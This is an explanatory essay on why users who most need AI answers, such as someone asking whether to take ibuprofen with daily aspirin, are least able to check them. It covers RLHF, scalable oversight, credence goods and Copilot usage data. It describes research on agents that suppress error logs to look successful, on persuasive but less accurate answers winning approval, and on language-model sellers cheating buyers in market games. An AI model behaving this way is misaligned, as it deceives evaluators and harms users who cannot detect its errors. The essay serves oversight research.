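# Why the people who most need AI answers are least able to audit them

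## What the mismatch is and who does the judging

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT about things they do not know, and that same lack of knowledge makes it hard for them to tell whether the answer is right. This matters to the person who acts on the answer, and also to everyone else who uses the assistant, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of the assistants' answers.

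Someone who takes low-dose aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack might get a headache and ask an AI assistant whether they can also take ibuprofen. Questions like this are ordinary. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, found that 22% of US adults said they use chatbots for information about treatments.

### What it takes to check the reply

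Suppose the assistant replies that the combination is fine. Whether that is right for this person depends on several details, which the US Food and Drug Administration's science paper *Concomitant Use of Ibuprofen and Aspirin* (2006) sets out. Aspirin protects the heart by permanently blocking an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that clump together into clots. Ibuprofen temporarily occupies a nearby site on the same enzyme. If ibuprofen gets there first, it interferes with the aspirin's binding, and by the time the ibuprofen comes off, the body has already excreted some of the aspirin.

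Because the order and timing of the doses matter, the FDA advised people on immediate-release aspirin to take any 400 mg dose of ibuprofen at least 30 minutes after the aspirin or at least 8 hours before it. For aspirin with an enteric coating, which delays absorption, it had too little data to make a recommendation. An occasional ibuprofen probably does little harm, because the effect of daily aspirin lasts a long time. All of this rested on laboratory measurements of platelets, and nobody had run a trial that counted heart attacks.

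To check the reply, the person would need nearly the same information they were asking for: which kind of aspirin they take, that the kind matters, and in what order and how far apart to take the tablets.

They could look it up instead, but that helps less than one might expect. The FDA's consumer page *Information about Taking Ibuprofen and Aspirin Together* allows using both but recommends asking a doctor about the timing. In Britain, the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* advises against taking ibuprofen with aspirin without talking to a pharmacist or doctor. The two pages are compatible because the American one is about protecting the heart, while the British one treats aspirin as a painkiller from the same family as ibuprofen and warns of added side effects. A reader who doesn't know that sees one official page allowing the combination and another advising against it. The NHS also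 lists blood-pressure medicines and several antidepressants as reasons to see a doctor before taking ibuprofen, and the person may not have thought to mention those to the assistant.

Trying it out doesn't settle anything either, because the headache goes away in both cases and a person can't feel a weaker effect on platelets.

The mistakes assistants make in this area can also be hard to see. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) introduced *MedPIC-Bench*, a set of test questions that includes pairs in which one changed fact about the patient decides whether a safety rule applies. The models tended to keep their old verdict after the change. Someone who looks up such a rule will find it confirmed, because the rule is sound and the error is in applying it to them.

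### Asking to learn and asking to save work

Query intent is what the user wants from a question. The ibuprofen question is a knowledge-seeking query because the person asking does not know the answer. A pharmacist who asks an assistant to turn her own notes on ibuprofen into a leaflet is making a labour-saving query. She could have written the leaflet herself, and she will notice if it says three hours instead of eight.

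Intent and ease of checking tend to go together, but not always. Someone baffled by an error message can ask for a fix, run the program and see whether the error has gone, without understanding the fix. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this outcome-based evaluation and points out that many questions have no good test of this kind. A diagnosis often can't be tested this way in time to be useful. A tenant who asks whether a clause in the lease is enforceable may only find out in court.

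Someone who could do without an AI's answer may still find it hard to check. A lawyer who could research a point of law herself might ask an assistant to do it to save an afternoon. She can easily judge whether the memo reads well, but to be sure it overlooks no contrary case, she would have to redo much of the research. A programmer who wants a routine function and already has tests, however, can check it in seconds.

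The closest thing to a measure of intent in real use is a classifier that sorts ChatGPT messages into Asking, Doing and Expressing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reproduces its instructions, which define Asking as seeking information or advice, and Doing as requesting an output such as an email or code. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* counts 49% of messages as Asking. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that health questions lean towards Asking and translation leans strongly towards Doing.

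These categories are based on the form of the request, though, so they are a poor guide to what the user knows. A request to translate a letter into Japanese counts as Doing, even if the user reads no Japanese and cannot check the translation. A doctor's question about a dose she half remembers counts as Asking, but she will probably recognise a wrong answer. The 49% is therefore a rough estimate of how often people come for information, not of the share of users who cannot judge the reply.

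### Who judges, and where the verdict goes

The user judges a reply first by acting on it. If the person with the headache accepts a wrong answer, that is overreliance, and they bear the consequences. They may also click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which records whether they were satisfied. Users can easily be satisfied without knowing the facts. Only 5% of the people in Pew's survey who use chatbots for health call the information unhelpful, and Pew did not ask whether it was correct.

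Companies use the click differently. Some applications may feed users' preferences directly into training, while others only use them to compare models (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). OpenAI has done both: it looks at thumbs when it tests a new model on a small group of users, and in April 2025 it also trained a model on them, in an update it soon withdrew (OpenAI, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

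A rater is someone a company pays to score or compare AI outputs for training or evaluation. Raters read another person's question with two or more replies and judge the replies using written instructions. They don't have the problem the person is asking about, and they don't act on the answer. Their judgments don't help the person who asked, but they become training data and so affect later replies to other people.

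Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at a task. In research on this problem, a judge decides which answer is correct after hearing from a more knowledgeable AI, under fixed rules called a protocol. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers test the protocol by comparing the judge's verdicts with the right answers. If the protocol works, developers could train models on such verdicts.

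*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a medical case from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A group of people without clinical training would try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Experts would judge the result at the end.

Two protocols recur in the experiments:

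- **Consultancy.** One AI argues for one answer, often one that the experimenters assigned to it, and the judge may question it. In open consultancy the AI argues for the answer it chose itself.
- **Debate.** Two AIs argue against each other before the judge, who then picks an answer. If one of them argues that the timing of the ibuprofen makes no difference, the other can bring up the eight hours.

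### How raters' verdicts train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turns raters' verdicts into a model's behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to make InstructGPT out of the language model GPT-3. Starting from a model that can already follow instructions, it goes like this:

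1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. Raters compare the replies and mark which they prefer. OpenAI hired a team of 40 contractors, whom it picked with a screening test.
3. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences.
4. They train the original model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The usual reward model gives each reply a number, r, and turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

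P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose reply A tells the person with the headache, in one confident line, that the two medicines are fine together, while reply B is longer and explains the timing. If raters pick A in 73% of comparisons, training pushes r_A to about one point above r_B. The formula doesn't include whether A is true. If the raters missed the error, the reward model learns to score such replies highly, and step 4 produces more of them. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for step 4, none with human labels, so the reward model stood in for the raters throughout.

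Even a careful rater's choice doesn't establish that a reply is correct. Lambert stresses that the chosen reply is often just the best of those shown, all of which may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues likewise say their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

RLHF is now only one part of training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for tasks like mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and AI models supply some of the feedback that used to come from people. The leading labs do not disclose how they mix human and AI feedback. OpenAI says it considers correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, among other things, when choosing its reward signals. A rater's mistake about ibuprofen therefore does not pass directly into the product. But it is harder to write a program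 that checks medical advice than one that checks a sum, so training on questions like this one still depends heavily on the judgement of a person or a model.

Collecting preferences makes sense because, as Lambert puts it, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is plainly true of a poem but much less clear in the aspirin example, because a rater needs the facts that a good reply would contain to choose well between A and B.

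### Counting the errors that get through

To measure how well anyone judges, researchers need the ground truth: the correct answer, established independently of the evaluator they are testing. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, show what this involves for everyday questions about ibuprofen and paracetamol. Two annotators applied the dosing rules from product labels to 230 questions and agreed on 222. For 42 of the questions, the right answer was that the question left out something necessary or called for clinical judgement. (The eight models they tested, several of them small, approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibit.)

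A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts as correct. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator recognises as wrong. If an evaluator sees 100 wrong answers and rejects 60, the detection rate is 60% and there are 40 false positives. "Positive" here means that the evaluator judged the answer correct, whereas in medical screening a positive result indicates a possible problem.

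An evaluator's detection rate needs to be read alongside the number of right answers they reject, since anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 90 of 100 replies are right, someone who accepts them all is 90% accurate but has caught none of the 10 errors.

### Why an evaluator misses an error

**Lack of knowledge.** The person with the headache could read the reply for an hour without noticing that it omits enteric coating, because they do not know that coating matters. This is a skill gap, meaning that the disadvantage remains even when the judge can see all the material. Bowman and colleagues tested this kind of gap with specialist exam questions.

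**Lack of time** can lead to mistakes. A rater might well get the ibuprofen question right with the FDA's paper and half an hour, but wrong in two minutes. Bowman and colleagues imposed this limit by giving people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Leike describes an experiment with school mathematics so easy that the researchers had to limit judges to 45 seconds per solution.

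A judge may lack access to the information or tests needed to check an answer. The user may have thrown away the box that says which aspirin it is, and the rater doesn't know what else the user takes. Many debate experiments deliberately use a hidden-text setting, in which the judge may not read a document that the AI has read. In a bug-finding experiment that Leike describes, the judges saw the code but weren't allowed to run it or write tests for it.

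The three can overlap. A rater who has five minutes with a long story partly lacks access too, since most of the text goes unread. But they call for different remedies. More time helps a hurried rater, and showing the document helps a judge who could not see it, but neither does much for someone who would not understand it. This affects how widely a result applies. In a hidden-text experiment, the judge is usually an ordinary competent reader, and one honest quotation from the document may settle the question, but a quotation from the FDA's paper about competition for a binding site on an enzyme may not help the person with the headache.

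It is also harder than it sounds to find people who cannot already do the task, as the experiment required. Bowman and colleagues recruited five participants for each of two tasks. Working without the AI, one person in each group did far better than the rest, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories, so the researchers left both out of the results.

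## Theory: why needing an answer and being unable to check it go together

Even if most people can judge most answers fairly well, an assistant's mistakes can reach mainly those who won't notice them, because the people who ask about a subject are not a random sample.

### Counting questions instead of people

Let q be how often a person asks about a subject, and d their detection rate for answers about it. The average of d over everybody, E[d], describes a typical person. But someone who asks four times as often as their neighbour also receives about four times as many wrong answers. The detection rate that a typical question meets is therefore an average weighted by q, which is E[qd]/E[q]. The covariance of q and d measures whether they rise and fall together, and equals E[qd] − E[q]E[d]. Substituting it in gives:

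detection rate met by the average query = E[d] + Cov(q,d)/E[q]

If the people who ask the most questions are the least able to detect errors, the covariance between asking and detecting is negative, and the average query comes from someone worse at detecting errors than the average person.

Suppose half the population are experts, who ask at a rate of 0.2 and catch 80% of errors, and half are novices, who ask at a rate of 0.8 and catch 20%. (The numbers here and in the next part are illustrations, not estimates.) The average person catches 50% of errors. E[q] is 0.5 and E[qd] is 0.16, so the covariance is 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09. Dividing by E[q] gives −0.18, so the chance that the reader catches the average error is only 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, or 32%.

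The same person can be an expert in one subject and a novice in another. A pharmacist who never asks AI about ibuprofen may ask it about her lease every week. If we count each pair of a person and a subject as one unit, the covariance between needing an answer and being able to check it can be negative even if everyone is an expert in something. This is probably the better reason to expect a negative covariance, because it doesn't require anyone to be ignorant in general.

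The 32% also depends on the assistant being wrong equally often for both groups. It may be wrong more often for experts if they ask harder questions. Suppose it gets 20% of the experts' questions wrong and 5% of the novices'. Both groups then receive the same number of errors (0.2 × 0.20 = 0.8 × 0.05), and the chance of catching the average error is back to 50%.

The covariance doesn't have to be negative either. Programmers, for example, may use assistants all day and run tests on the output, which makes the covariance more positive. Records from deployed assistants give some evidence of its sign in real use.

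### What approval rewards

Now suppose that a developer trains an assistant on approval, that evaluators always approve right answers, and that they approve wrong ones unless they spot the error. If p is the assistant's accuracy, then:

approval = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

This equals 1 − (1 − p)d, so the assistant loses approval only for errors that somebody catches. It can gain approval by making fewer errors or by making its errors harder to catch, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

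Compare a plain style of answering with a persuasive one that is less accurate:

| | Plain style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Detection rate of lay evaluators | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Approval from lay evaluators | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Detection rate of expert evaluators | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Approval from expert evaluators | 0.920 | 0.895 |

Lay evaluators prefer the persuasive style, even though it is wrong 50% more often than the plain style, while experts prefer the plain one. If lay evaluators detect 10% of errors, the persuasive style could be wrong half the time and still tie with the plain style in their judgments.

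If both groups give feedback, the plain style wins only when experts supply more than about 58% of it. In the earlier example, experts sent a fifth of the queries. If they also supplied a fifth of the feedback, the persuasive style would win by 0.967 to 0.944.

This reversal happens only if the less accurate style hides errors better, by enough to outweigh its lower accuracy. Poor detection alone is not enough, because if evaluators caught 10% of errors in both styles, the plain style would still win, by 0.990 to 0.985. The margin would be much smaller than if they caught 80% in both (0.920 to 0.880), so the developer would need more feedback to see it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore requires that some styles hide errors this well and that training finds them, and studies of paid raters have tested both.

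### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Most mathematical analyses of RLHF assume the evaluator sees everything the AI did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens without that assumption. They note that ChatGPT users, for instance, can click thumbs-up on an answer without seeing the web pages the model read.

In this model, the evaluator sees an observation, forms a belief about what produced it, and calculates the outcome's expected value under that belief. The evaluator then compares two observations by applying the same kind of formula as the reward model to these expected values. If the developer treats the feedback as though the evaluator had seen everything, the reward model learns to score a course of events by how good it looks rather than how good it is.

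The difference between the two has two parts. Overestimation is the amount by which something looks better than it is, and underestimation the amount by which it looks worse. On average, then:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training settles on a policy (a way of behaving) that looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. By this equation, it must have more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues proved this for cases where the same events always produce the same observation. They call it "deceptive inflation" when a policy increases overestimation and looks better as a result, and "overjustification" when it reduces underestimation in a way that lowers true value.

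In their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, and the evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or tried, failed and hidden the errors. If the evaluator thinks the agent is unlikely enough to have hidden errors, training favours hiding them.

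In the other example, a successful installation prints no message by default. An evaluator who too readily suspects that silence means the agent did nothing will push it towards padding its output with a long log they would rather not read, whereas too much trust leads to hidden errors. In simulations, the agent's behaviour changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion the theory predicted.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child who has to clean the house but wants to go out and play. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see it, while they are trying to watch television, is overjustification. Emmons also says that the definition deliberately leaves out what the agent knows or intends, so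 an agent that stumbles on hiding errors through trial and error, and is rewarded for it, still counts as deceptive.

The approval formula above left out overjustification because it was based on the assumption that evaluators approve every right answer. If an evaluator is suspicious, an assistant that knows the eight-hour rule for ibuprofen might learn to surround it with so many references and warnings that the reader misses it.

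The theorem is about evaluators who lack access, but much the same reasoning applies to those who lack skill. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the model to evaluators who see everything and still misjudge it, such as someone who reads a whole proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

Both papers suggest modeling what the evaluator believes as a remedy. If a developer knows that the evaluator took a missing log entry to mean "skipped", they can treat the low score as a judgment of skipping. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. The method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

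Even if we knew exactly what the evaluator believed, their feedback may not reveal everything about what they value. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback can show how much the evaluator values each case. In practice, nobody knows what each rater believes. The proof also assumes unlimited feedback and perfect training, so it shows which errors to expect but not how common they will be.

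### Do people know when they can't judge?

Novices who realised that they couldn't judge an answer might leave it unrated or ask an expert such as a pharmacist. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that people often don't realise this, because recognising a right answer takes the same skills as producing one. On tests of humour, grammar and logic, students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. In one study, some students also marked other students' grammar tests. The weakest students marked less accurately than the best ones, and did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work.

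Part of this is arithmetic. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile. If everyone guessed they were at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by about 47 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by about 27. Luck adds to the effect, because a group chosen for low scores includes people who did worse than usual. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, explained the results roughly this way, as regression to the mean combined with a general habit of rating oneself above average. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) compared people's measured intelligence with their own estimates of it, using methods meant to avoid this statistical artefact. They found little sign that low scorers were especially bad at rating themselves.

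The selection argument requires that novices miss errors, not that they are unusually overconfident, so it doesn't depend on who is right about this. If everyone's self-rating is only loosely related to their skill, as the critics' explanation implies, novices still get little warning that they might miss errors.

### Mechanics, doctors and credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, mostly with doctors and car mechanics in mind. Phillip Nelson distinguished goods that buyers can inspect before paying, such as clothes, from goods they can judge only after trying them, such as wine. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

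Economists use the term "credence good" in two ways, according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011). In the first, the buyer can see whether their problem is gone but doesn't know what was needed to solve it. A car owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or only an adjustment. In the second, the buyer knows what they want but can't see whether they got it, as with tuna caught by dolphin-friendly methods. AI answers can be of either kind. A fix that makes an error message disappear is like the car repair, because the user can't tell whether it was the right fix. The answer about ibuprofen is more like the tuna, because the person wants a true answer and can't tell whether they got one.

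In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain that a dishonest expert can provide such a buyer with too little, provide more than the buyer needs, or charge for work not done. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the idea that experts treat people who can check their work differently, although doctors and their families may also differ in health or attitudes to surgery.

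Buyers manage partly because institutions reduce how much they need to check. Warranties and legal liability make it costly for sellers to provide too little. Doctors who can't sell the drugs they prescribe have less reason to overprescribe. The fixed part of a taxi fare gives drivers a reason to seek new passengers instead of taking a long route. Trade bodies publish standard repair times so that customers can compare them with their bills.

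In theory, prices can help too. Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic 2 and a large one costs 6, and the customer can see which one was done. A mechanic who charges 3 and 7 makes a profit of 1 either way, so he has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. A customer who knows nothing about engines can still look for equal markups like these.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory predicts that, if some other conditions hold, the market works when buyers can verify the treatment or sellers are liable for solving the problem. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 participants who played buyers and sellers. Liability made a large difference, but verifiability made little or no difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers often provided too little treatment.

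Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, modelled an authority that monitors whether experts report their diagnoses truthfully. When experts set the prices, more monitoring generally did not benefit clients, because experts can charge more when clients trust them more.

The least informed buyers are not always the main victims. *Consumer Information in a Market for Expert Services* (Hyndman and Ozerturk, 2008) models an expert who never cheats uninformed buyers alone, and who most often cheats informed buyers who stand to gain a lot from the expensive treatment. However, "informed" here means that buyers know how much they would benefit from that treatment, not that they can check the diagnosis.

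The analogy with AI is imperfect because these sellers know the truth and choose whether to cheat, while an assistant may simply be wrong. Liability could still help by giving the company a reason to find errors that its users can't. But somebody has to show afterwards that the answer was wrong and did harm, which would be hard for someone who took ibuprofen at the wrong time and had a heart attack two years later.

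### Language models as sellers

Two recent papers put language models into this kind of market. In both, four experts compete for four customers, each equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the customer, who can instead leave with 1.6. The expert sees which problem the customer has and chooses between a cheap treatment that solves only the small one and an expensive treatment that solves either.

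In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran one-round markets with people, AI models and mixtures of the two. When models played both sides and sellers were not liable, no trade succeeded. The selling models set high prices and consistently intended to cheat, and the buying models distrusted them.

Human buyers were less willing to approach a model than a human expert when there was no liability. Markets with model sellers were generally less efficient than all-human ones, yet the models earned more than human sellers, at the buyers' expense. In one condition, the models had data from earlier human markets and buyers could verify the treatment. These models set sensible prices and attracted more customers, then undertreated them on a large scale.

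Results were better when human experts could hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Many chose one that favoured overall efficiency over their own profit. When buyers could see the objective, these experts took most of the business, and the market did better than the all-human one. The gain disappeared when buyers couldn't see the objective.

Buyers couldn't assess the treatment, so in effect they judged the seller's aims, which they could understand. The idea is promising, but in the experiment the stated objective was the one the model actually had. A company's public description of what it trains its assistant to do is much weaker evidence of the assistant's actual objective.

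In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers and ran some markets for 16 rounds. In single-round markets, trade mostly broke down unless sellers were liable or were instructed to favour efficiency. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but sellers not instructed to care about others kept cheating. Buyers responded to low prices but not to what the profit margins implied about sellers' motives. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects.

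Giving the buyer an AI of its own did not remove the problem. But the games build in a reason to cheat. An assistant answering a question about headaches doesn't earn more by recommending one tablet over another, so the rate of cheating in these markets does not show how often assistants mislead users. The buying models also couldn't examine the problem themselves, whereas a real AI checker often could.

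### Choosing between two experts

Philosophers have asked what someone can do if they can't check the answer itself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has no usable opinions about a subject and hears two experts disagree about it. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, but Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes do better. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' assessments (including credentials), signs of bias, and track records.

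**Arguments** are the hardest to use, because many premises will be claims only an expert can assess. But a novice may notice that one expert replies to every point while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more. A judge in an AI debate could resort to roughly the same inference. Goldman warns against relying on how quick and smooth someone is, since a well-coached witness can be both. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so smoothness is nearly useless for judging them.

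An outsider can find out about interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman uses probabilities to show that agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if one is copying the other. Suppose an assistant calls 80% of safe medicine combinations safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. Hearing "safe" multiplies the odds that a combination is safe by 4, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a second assistant is equally reliable and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement multiplies the odds by 4 again, and the reader reaches 94%. If it always repeats the first one's verdict, the reader should stay at 80%.

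A second source adds evidence if it is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong, even if the two aren't fully independent. For example, a critic who hears an expert's reasons, tests them and then agrees adds evidence. But if two assistants learned the same mistaken rule from the same web pages, their agreement adds little on that question, and a user can't easily tell when this has happened.

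Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle, arguing that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra holds for a follower who copies the leader as readily when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right, but it is unclear how many real followers do this.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2000, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. If someone is repeatedly right about such things, a novice can reasonably conclude that this person has some expertise, and can extend some of that trust to the people they train or recommend.

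### Where the argument is weaker

Sometimes checking an answer takes far less knowledge than producing it. Someone who doesn't know how to factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether they give that number. In cases like this d is high for everyone, so it makes little difference who asks. Omissions, like the one about the aspirin's coating, have no such shortcut.

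Users can find out whether other answers were right by using them, as with Goldman's eclipse. Whether this helps training depends on when users give feedback. A user who clicks thumbs-up right after reading an answer rates it before knowing whether it was right. The tenant who learns in court that the assistant was wrong about the lease is unlikely to go back and change the rating.

Reputation could help people who can't judge individual answers, because a minority of experts could find the errors and warn everyone else. The experiments above test this poorly, because buyers learned only how a seller had treated them personally. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers, but the chance to diagnose their own problems did not.

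But a rating that averages the satisfaction of users who miss most errors has the same weakness as the approval score. An assistant also has one reputation for many subjects, and a programmer's good experience with its code is weak evidence that its advice on medicines is reliable.

### Can you hire an expert you can't judge?

These points lead to a disagreement about how much help a non-expert needs. On one view, you can't reliably buy expertise that you can't judge. Someone who doesn't understand a field may choose the wrong adviser, ask the wrong questions and fail to notice bad answers. Hiring a second adviser to assess the first doesn't obviously help, because the person then has to judge the second. The same problem applies to an AI that helps people check other AIs, since it would be one more adviser to judge. It also applies to Goldman's criteria, because a person may need some of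 the expertise they lack to tell whether a rebuttal is relevant or a credential is the right one.

The opposing view is that people could judge most answers but lack the time. A competent reviewer could check an AI agent's change to a program by reading the code, studying the tests and going through the agent's record step by step, and would eventually know whether the change was good or did harm. But they couldn't do that for thousands of changes a day. On this view, an aid to checking only has to help people reach a sound judgement faster, for example by pointing to the line that looks wrong. It doesn't have to give them abilities they could never have had. Developers could also collect fewer judgements and spend more time on each, if models learn enough from a small number.

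The cost view seems right for a rater who only lacks time. It may even be right for the person with the headache, since an educated adult can understand why the coating matters once somebody explains it. But that person won't look for a problem unless they suspect there is one, and a confident reply gives them no reason to suspect one.

The first view is more convincing where understanding takes years of training, or where no later event will show who was right. Even there, the chain of advisers can end with one whose record outsiders can check. But that record supports trust mainly on similar questions, and people may most want a very capable AI's help on questions where nobody has a record yet.

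## Records from deployed assistants: who asks, and what their feedback rewards

Companies that run AI assistants hold records that could help show whether errors mostly reach people who won't notice them. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) uses records from Microsoft's Bing Copilot to estimate how much users know about the subjects they ask about.

### How much the people asking seem to know

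The researchers began with a random sample of 677,801 conversations from June 2024 in which the user wrote at least two messages. They kept the ones mainly in English, dropped subjects where expertise hardly matters, such as travel, and drew 25,033 conversations from ten other subjects. Just over half of these came from creative writing and programming.

OpenAI's model GPT-4-Turbo then rated expertise on a five-step scale. It rated the user from the user's messages alone, and the assistant from the assistant's messages alone. The instructions said that a novice may ask vague questions or start from wrong assumptions, and that an expert can state accurate facts and cite authoritative sources. The model also estimated, from the replies alone, the level of expertise the assistant seemed to assume in the user.

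| Level | User | Assistant | User the replies seemed to address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 1.7% | 37.2% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |

The user ranked below the assistant in 80.1% of conversations. In 57.4%, the assistant seemed to write for someone more knowledgeable than the user's messages suggested, which probably makes its replies harder to check.

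These figures are consistent with the idea that most errors reach people who are poorly equipped to notice them. They also count conversations rather than people, which is appropriate for an estimate about the average query. But they don't show that the covariance between asking questions and detecting errors is negative, because that depends on how people who ask compare with people who don't. Most people can't program, so even beginners who ask about programming may know more about it than the average person.

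The labels are also rough. Three of the researchers rated 150 conversations by hand and found five levels so hard to tell apart that they used three. Their ratings matched a three-level version of the model's labels at least 70% of the time. For the users' labels, that may be no better than always choosing the lowest level. If that level combined novices and beginners, it would hold about three-quarters of users, so always choosing it would match the model's labels about three-quarters of the time.

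The count of novices probably includes skilled people who only want to save labour. A novelist who types "make this shorter" reveals nothing about how well she writes, and writing and editing made up 36% of the sample.

### What seemed to satisfy them

A language model also estimated each user's satisfaction, on a scale from −100 to 100, from signs in the conversation. At every user level, the score tended to be higher when the assistant's replies looked proficient or expert. When the user ranked above the assistant, the score was negative even at a gap of one level and fell further as the gap widened. The gap was barely correlated with satisfaction for simple tasks such as recalling a fact (−0.04), but moderately correlated for complex ones (−0.29).

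Palta and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were correct, so their results don't show that novices like whatever sounds expert and that experts are not fooled by it. Replies that sound expert may also be better on average, in which case users are right to prefer them.

The table suggests a more mundane explanation for the negative scores. The assistant looked like a novice in 17.3% of conversations, but rarely like a beginner or an intermediate. Many of its novice-level replies were probably refusals, misunderstandings or small talk. Few users ranked as proficient or expert, so most who outranked the assistant had probably received such a reply, which would annoy people whatever their expertise.

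Average scores by subject are also inconclusive. Mathematics and logic had the only negative average, −11.0, compared with 18.4 for biology. This could mean that users approve less when they can tell what is wrong, since they can often check a calculation. But programmers can run their code, and programming scored 14.4. Assistants in mid-2024 were also much worse at mathematics than they are now, so users may have had more to complain about.

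### Guessing expertise from what people type

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, adapted the instructions for rating users to an assistant that answers questions about a business software product. In 1,198 earlier queries, experts used more jargon and longer sentences than intermediate users, and their ratings were slightly higher, as they should have been.

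The researchers then gave 16 people two timed sets of eight questions from the product's certification exams and let them consult the assistant. This time the novices wrote queries that were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon, and the model rated the novices' expertise at 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.44 for the experts. The novices had often copied the exam question word for word, despite instructions not to. Li and colleagues suspect that the novices didn't know how to break the problem down.

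Anyone who pastes in a hospital letter or a lease clause does much the same thing. The Copilot figures may therefore miss some novices and count some experts who wrote short commands as novices.

The exam also gives a small example of the selection effect. Novices averaged 17.6 queries each, intermediates 12.0 and experts 10.3. The researchers excluded three more experts who finished without asking anything, and including them lowers the experts' average to about six, a third of the novices' rate. Experts mostly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, and they were more likely to recognise and ignore anything it made up.

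Among these people, those who asked most were also the worst at spotting errors. But the groups were tiny, and everyone faced the same questions. Outside an exam, experts bring harder questions of their own, which may lead them to ask more often and the assistant to make more mistakes.

Inferring expertise from a single question is harder still. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) gave GPT-4o questions from two academic test sets, five times each, and asked it to place the person asking at one of five levels of expertise or answer "unknown". With a simple prompt, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 28% of the time on questions from a wide range of subjects, and agreement between the five runs was only 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On school science questions, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time, which is sensible because an exam question gives no clue about who pasted it in.

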